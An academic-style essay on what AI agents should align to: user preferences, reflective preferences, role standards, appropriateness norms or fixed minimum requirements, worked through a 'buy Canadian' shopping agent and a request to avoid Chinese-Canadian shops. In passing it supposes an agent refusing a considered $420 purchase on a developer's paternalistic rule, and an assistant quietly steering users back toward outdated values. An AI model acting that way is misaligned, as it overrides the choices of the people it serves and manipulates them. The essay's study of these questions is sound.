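Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that designers must make such judgements and try to write them down. They argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, so alignment should govern the whole path that a person's preferences take. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. For the Toronto user, these might be a low price, a warm coat, being someone who keeps their commitments, and loyalty to Canada. The AI should improve the person's well-being subject to five constraints:

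- *Inner coherence*: it should not create too much conflict between the layers.
- *Reflective endorsement*: the person should not reject the path when they look back from its end.
- *Bounded influence*: it should not move their preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

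Using several constraints is sensible, because one can rule out what another allows. Reflective endorsement is the same as the later-self test, which Bob would pass. Bounded influence might prevent his conversion, and epistemic integrity should, since he ends up believing falsehoods. The selective explanation of trade is harder to rule out, because it could correct the user's beliefs about prices while leaving their beliefs about garment workers as inaccurate as before, which epistemic integrity allows.

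Bounded influence has a different difficulty. Kanwal and Tran measure the gap between the person's expected preferences with the AI and those under some baseline, then limit both the gap at each moment and its sum over time. Suppose a balanced explanation permanently lowers the importance the user gives to Canadian origin from 8 out of 10 to 7, and it would otherwise have stayed at 8. With monthly measurements, this one-point gap adds up to 12 points over a year and 60 over five years. A lasting change of mind therefore uses up more of the cumulative limit than a passing whim, even if the user had good reasons for it.

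Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline could sometimes be minimal intervention, but that a human tutor might be a better comparison in education. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination or addiction. This is the problem of adaptive preferences, since leaving these people alone would preserve the effects of deprivation on them. For now, the paper is mostly a list of decisions a developer would have to make, including the limits, the measure of distance and the baseline, and it reports no experiments.

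Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, study what happens when an assistant is too loyal to a user's past. In their simulations, an assistant gradually updates its model *M* of the user's values *V*, and its behaviour also pulls the user towards that model:

Change in *V* due to the AI = α × (*M* − *V*)

Here α is the strength of the pull. Suppose the tariffs end and the importance the user gives to Canadian origin drops from 8 to 2, but the agent still estimates it at 8. If α is 0.3, the agent pulls the user back up by 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points. It might do this just by reminding them at each purchase that they care about Canadian jobs. The result can be *value lock-in*, in which people keep values that no longer suit their circumstances. In the model, people use an assistant more when it matches their values, so a user with outdated values can stay satisfied for a long time with an assistant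 that matches them.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend assistants that adapt as their users change. Their model makes the large assumption that some set of values is best for each environment, and it includes no real users. But it does show that an agent can influence a user without arguing with them. For a standing instruction, a neutral question every few months, such as "do you still want me to favour Canadian goods?", would probably steer the user less than a lecture on trade or a reminder of what they once said.

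## Whether preferences are the right thing to interpret

Some researchers think a user's preferences are the wrong target for an agent, even if it estimates them perfectly. Checking every few months whether the user still wants Canadian goods would keep the estimate up to date, but it would not address this objection. Most of these researchers still want the agent to know what its user prefers, but they want something else to determine how it uses that knowledge.

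### What a ranking leaves out

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating preferences as the basic unit of what people care about. A preference only orders two options and doesn't record why. They call preference a "thin" concept, unlike "thick" ones such as beauty, humour or health, which both describe something and evaluate it. The missing reason matters when an agent meets something new. An agent that knows only that a user ranked coat B above coat A can't tell whether they would want gloves that an American firm knits in Montreal, but it could make a decent guess if it knew that they want to keep skilled work in Canada.

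Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each of their values separately, weighs those evaluations against each other as far as they can, and then decides. The Toronto user would put B and C above A and D on Canadian jobs, put A and C above B and D on Canadian ownership, and rank the coats D, A, B, C on price. Every coat is worse than every other coat on at least one of these counts. If the user is sure that a Canadian owner is worth the $50 difference between D and A, the agent can drop D, but it still can't rank the other three. The earlier expected-value calculation avoided this problem only by scoring every coat on one scale.

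A single scale can work in a narrow context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of grocery shopping, where people usually know how to weigh quality against cost. Buying one coat may be similar, but a standing instruction that also covers holidays and streaming services is too broad, and a model of the user's grocery choices is unlikely to carry over to it.

Alignment with informed preferences has been called a "partial solution". If a user changes their mind about a coat after learning who owns it, the later preference is clearly better informed. But preferences can also drift, or change because someone deliberately takes up a new way of life, and then neither the old preference nor the new one is necessarily better informed.

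A defender of reflective preference can fairly reply that much of this counts only against bare rankings. Williams's drinker had a reason for pointing at the bottle, and idealising his preference was meant to find that reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are partly sympathetic. They suggest treating many human errors as the expected result of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to choices made after longer deliberation. They think this might avoid the difficulty of separating wants from mistakes, though it adds the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary.

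### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have an AI system follow the standards of its role instead of preferences. In their sketch, a good assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants or carry a preference from one context to another without good reason. It recognises that some choices are hard and helps the person make them without pretending to know which option is best. It understands that a person's values can take priority over their immediate request, and it allows those values to change. It also respects other people.

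Given "buy Canadian when you can", such an assistant would show the user coats B and C, with the owner, factory and price of each, and ask which to buy. Developers already ask their models to do something close to this, but the justification is different. On the reflective account, the agent asks because it is unsure what the user would choose, whereas this assistant would ask even if it could predict the answer, because helping people make their own hard choices is part of its job.

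Training already works a little like this, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a point Tomašev and colleagues repeat. When paid raters compare two answers from a language model, they mostly judge how well each one follows instructions or avoids harm, rather than which they would enjoy more. A rater could judge coat B a good response to "buy Canadian" without wanting a coat.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards. Shoppers, shops and developers might all agree that an agent must disclose its commissions, even if they never agreed on what "Canadian" means. Where real negotiation is impractical, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would accept standards that people *would* agree to. Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts then applies to these standards too. They could answer that the standards only limit what an AI system does and don't take anyone's decision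 away, but a shop that never accepted the terms might disagree.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) takes its standards from an existing legal relationship. It argues that developers plausibly owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, because users come to depend on systems that developers control. A company that earns $30 on coat D and $5 on coat B would then have a conflict of interest to address, even if every user ended up happy with D. This seems an advantage over relying on users' approval, which an agent can win through persuasion.

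*Positive Alignment* allows that role standards may sometimes override preferences, which creates a different danger. If a developer decided that good assistants protect their users' savings, the developer's agent might refuse to buy the $420 coat for someone who had thought about it and wanted it.

### Values with their own standards of success

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticises idealised preferences more directly. Some theorists try to "launder" preferences by removing the effects of bias, ignorance or addiction. The paper replies that nothing in a set of preferences determines what counts as full information or which conditions distort a choice, so answering those questions requires a view about how people should live. Carlsmith ran into the same problem when looking for the right procedure for reflection. A defender of idealised preferences can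 keep such views modest but still has to rely on some.

Edelman and colleagues are also wary of values written as plain text. When asked for their values, people often give slogans such as "Family Values", which may stand for a considered position or may only show which side they are on. "Buy Canadian" is also a slogan, and an agent that stores it as the user's value has learned very little.

They want *thick models of value*, which restrict the form a value can take while leaving its content open. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) give an example in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend needs it to be open and wants it to be intimate enough for a proper talk. Only the intimacy is a value,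 because whether the place is open has nothing to do with what the person cherishes.

By this definition, "at least 51% Canadian costs" is probably not one of the Toronto user's values, but "supporting my community" could be, once the user has explained what they look for. For example, they might look for purchases that help people near them keep doing work they're proud of.

That criterion has its own standard of success. The user who wore coat A for five years without reading the label was satisfied, but the purchase supported no sewing jobs in Canada. The criterion can also favour something outside the ranking. A tailor down the road might reline last year's coat for $90, which could do more for the community than buying any of the four. An agent that only had a ranking of A to D would never suggest it. (Some users will reply that they asked for a coat.)

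Klingefjord and colleagues tested a way of collecting such criteria. A chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to divisive requests, such as a Christian girl's question about abortion. It turned their answers into written criteria, and participants then judged which of two criteria was wiser in that situation. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought the result fair, even if their own criterion was not voted the wisest.

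This is encouraging evidence that people with opposed politics can accept the process. It doesn't show that an agent would shop better with the results, because Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for later work. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical. Participants also reported leaving with a better idea of what mattered to them, so the interview may have helped to form those values as well as uncover them.

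Edelman and colleagues still rely on reflection, since they want agents to separate fleeting wants from durable values that users "would endorse upon reflection". Their main change is to have the user reflect on what makes a purchase worthwhile rather than on which coat to buy. That looks more like an improvement to the reflective approach than a replacement for it.

### Doing what is appropriate

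In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that people share a hidden goal and disagree only because they haven't thought enough. They see coherent extrapolated volition as the purest form of this idea. In their view, societies contain lasting disagreements about fundamental things, and hold together through laws, courts and a shared sense of appropriate behaviour. What is appropriate depends on the setting and the role, so a comedy-writing assistant can make jokes that a customer-service assistant can't. People enforce these norms through social approval and disapproval.

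Leibo and colleagues think language models have already learned much of this. Researchers once worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Now somebody can tell a robot built on a language model to behave as a human janitor would.

By the same method, a developer could tell a shopping agent to behave like a good personal shopper in Toronto during a trade dispute. That person would know that "Canadian" can mean "not American", would mention who owns coat B, and wouldn't lecture a customer on the economics of trade. None of this requires predicting what the customer would think after a month of reflection. But custom doesn't settle what the instruction leaves unclear. Canadians disagree about whether ownership or manufacture matters more, and people have had little time to develop norms for software that shops for them.

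In a follow-up, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people would end up agreeing under ideal conditions. They compare it to the parallel axiom in geometry, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent theory. They would let communities shape the norms of the AI systems they use, within wider social limits. A garment workers' union and an investors' club could then give their agents different default meanings of "Canadian".

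This argument mainly counts against extrapolating the volition of all humanity. Two neighbours may never agree about coats, but each can still have a reflective preference for an agent to predict. The better evidence against extrapolating an individual's volition is that one person's judgement can depend on the order and wording of the facts.

### A floor that wishes can't override

*Position*, by Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan, proposes fixed minimum requirements for all AI systems. The objective is competence, meaning that the system solves the user's actual problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints that the system can't violate to get a better result. If no action satisfies them, it declines. Kazeev and Phan argue that each requirement can be judged by something other than anyone's approval. Accuracy is judged against the facts, competence by outcomes, honesty against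 the model's own estimate of what is true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

Kazeev and Phan regard flattery and benevolent lying as opposite kinds of deception, since flattery aims to win people's approval and benevolent lying aims to improve their lives. The honesty constraint rules out both. Under the constraint, a shopping agent could write a persuasive description of coat C but could not invent a customer's testimonial. It could still buy any of the four coats. Kazeev and Phan call the choice between jobs and ownership a legitimate tradeoff, because no outside benchmark makes one answer correct.

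They think extrapolated volition already implies half of their floor, accuracy and competence, because both are needed to work out what people would want if they knew more. They add honesty and lawfulness because people might not endorse these on reflection. They accept that their defence of the floor belongs to a particular tradition, but think the floor still differs from values that only a survey could establish, because it has external benchmarks.

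*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with a universal floor, local norms above it and personalisation within both. For an instruction like "buy Canadian", nearly all the interesting decisions fall in the personal layer. The floor matters more for instructions that harm somebody else.

### An instruction to avoid an ethnic group's shops

Suppose another user tells the agent never to order from shops owned by Chinese Canadians. The user has no complaint about the shops' goods or service, knows the relevant facts, has thought about the matter for years, holds the view consistently and doesn't wish to be free of it. Brandt's procedure would probably remove such an aversion in many people, since prejudice often depends on false beliefs. But full information and consistency don't guarantee its removal, and this user still prefers to discriminate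 on reflection.

A user boycotting China's exports and a user hostile to Chinese people might both ask for "nothing Chinese". Suppose a Chinese-Canadian family in Toronto sells coat C, which was made outside China, and a chain with no Chinese owners sells coat D, which was made in China. The boycotter will happily buy C but refuse D, while the hostile user will refuse to buy C from the family and may well buy D.

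A boycott of a state's exports usually responds to something its government has done, and can end when the government stops. The family can't do anything to get off the hostile user's list. Both instructions can hurt people who have done nothing wrong, including the workers who sew coat D. But the boycott affects those workers because it targets the exports of the country where they work, while the hostile instruction singles people out by ancestry.

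In practice, anger at a state can turn into avoidance of a people. *The cost of anti-Asian racism during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huang, Krupenkin and colleagues, 2023) used surveys, search trends and data on customer traffic to show that traffic at Asian restaurants in the United States fell by 18.4%. Boston College, where Krupenkin works, explains that this drop was relative to non-Asian restaurants, so a general fear of eating out can't account for it, and puts the lost revenue at $7.4 billion in 2020. Restaurants serving non-Chinese Asian food also lost customers, probably because many Americans mistook them for Chinese restaurants, Krupenkin says in *Anti-Asian discrimination cost Chinese restaurants $7.4 billion during the pandemic's first year* (2023).

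An agent could discriminate more thoroughly than those diners. Before each purchase, it could look up the shop's owner, infer their ethnicity from their name and apply the rule, and the owners would never learn why the orders had stopped. A shop can survive losing one customer but could close if it lost nearly a fifth of them.

Each of the alternatives to preference gives the agent some reason to refuse, but none is watertight.

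| View | Reason to refuse | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | A good assistant respects others and might refuse to harm them directly | Not buying from a shop may not count as direct harm |
| Edelman and colleagues | Some of their tests ask whether people could justify a value or norm to each other | Its form alone might admit "loyalty to my own people" |
| Leibo and colleagues | Wider society disapproves of ethnic discrimination | The user's own community may approve of it |
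| *Position* | An AI system need not carry out every lawful request | None of the four requirements clearly forbids this one |

The gap in the floor is surprising because Kazeev and Phan intend the floor to keep AI systems from endorsing things like caste segregation. Under their test, a tradeoff is legitimate if no outside benchmark favours one side and the system can serve either side without breaching the floor. A dislike that doesn't depend on a false belief seems to pass, and a shopper who avoids certain shops generally breaks no law. Kazeev and Phan do leave room for separate limits on lawful but harmful requests. Those limits, not the floor, would then have to rule out the shopper's request, and they need a justification that the four requirements don't supply.

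Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their theory has a weakness here, since a sense of what is appropriate can lead people to discriminate, and past societies considered slavery appropriate. Their later paper gives an example of a conflict that societies must manage, in which a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The paper helps explain how people live together despite such conflicts, but an AI agent still has to decide whose norms to follow.

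Negotiated standards give the best answer, especially the version Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer, which requires a justification that no affected person could reasonably reject. The family could reasonably reject a rule that lets agents screen sellers by ancestry, because it harms them for something they can't change. They would have a much weaker complaint about an agent that compares prices. "Buy Canadian" is less clear. It takes work from the people in Vietnam who sew coat A, but they might accept that shoppers may favour their own community, and want to do the same. The hostile user will dispute what is reasonable. Kazeev and Phan also warn that a negotiation among prejudiced people could approve the prejudice.

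### Interpreting an instruction and obeying it

A defender of reflective preference can reply that the theory covers only what a user wants and leaves open whether the agent should provide it, just as a translator can render an insult accurately without endorsing it. Good interpretation also helps the agent distinguish between the two users who said "nothing Chinese", whom it would treat alike if it considered only the wording. If it predicts that a user who heard about the family's shop would say "of course I didn't mean them", it can order coat C there. If it predicts that the user would want the family excluded, it has a reason to refuse.

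The reply is sound, but it implies that the critics' main point is correct. If whether the agent should act depends on another standard, then alignment requires more than serving a user's reflective preferences. Anyone who thinks an aligned agent simply does what its user would endorse must either give up that view or accept that the agent should follow the hostile order.

They could try adding empathy or fairness to the idealisation until the improved user no longer wanted to discriminate, but that would build the outside standard into the idealisation. Berlin's complaint would also apply, because the agent would be telling a bigot that they really want to shop with the family when they don't, which is less honest than refusing.

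Among the critics, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn its user's preferences, as a separate task from learning how to assist. Critics also rely on reflection to support their own standards. Kazeev and Phan base their minimum standard on what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues appeal to what people would agree to. So part of the dispute is about whose reflection counts. Only the user's reflection matters much when the agent chooses between coats B and C, but the family's also matters when it decides whether to screen shops by ancestry.

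The agent can keep its refusal narrow by telling the hostile user that it won't filter sellers by ethnicity, then showing them the coats and letting them pick the shop. It shouldn't quietly order from the family to teach the user a lesson, since that would override the user's decision and deceive them. The user can still avoid the family's shop, but they have to choose another one themselves each time. That may deter few people today, but it would matter more if most shopping went through agents.
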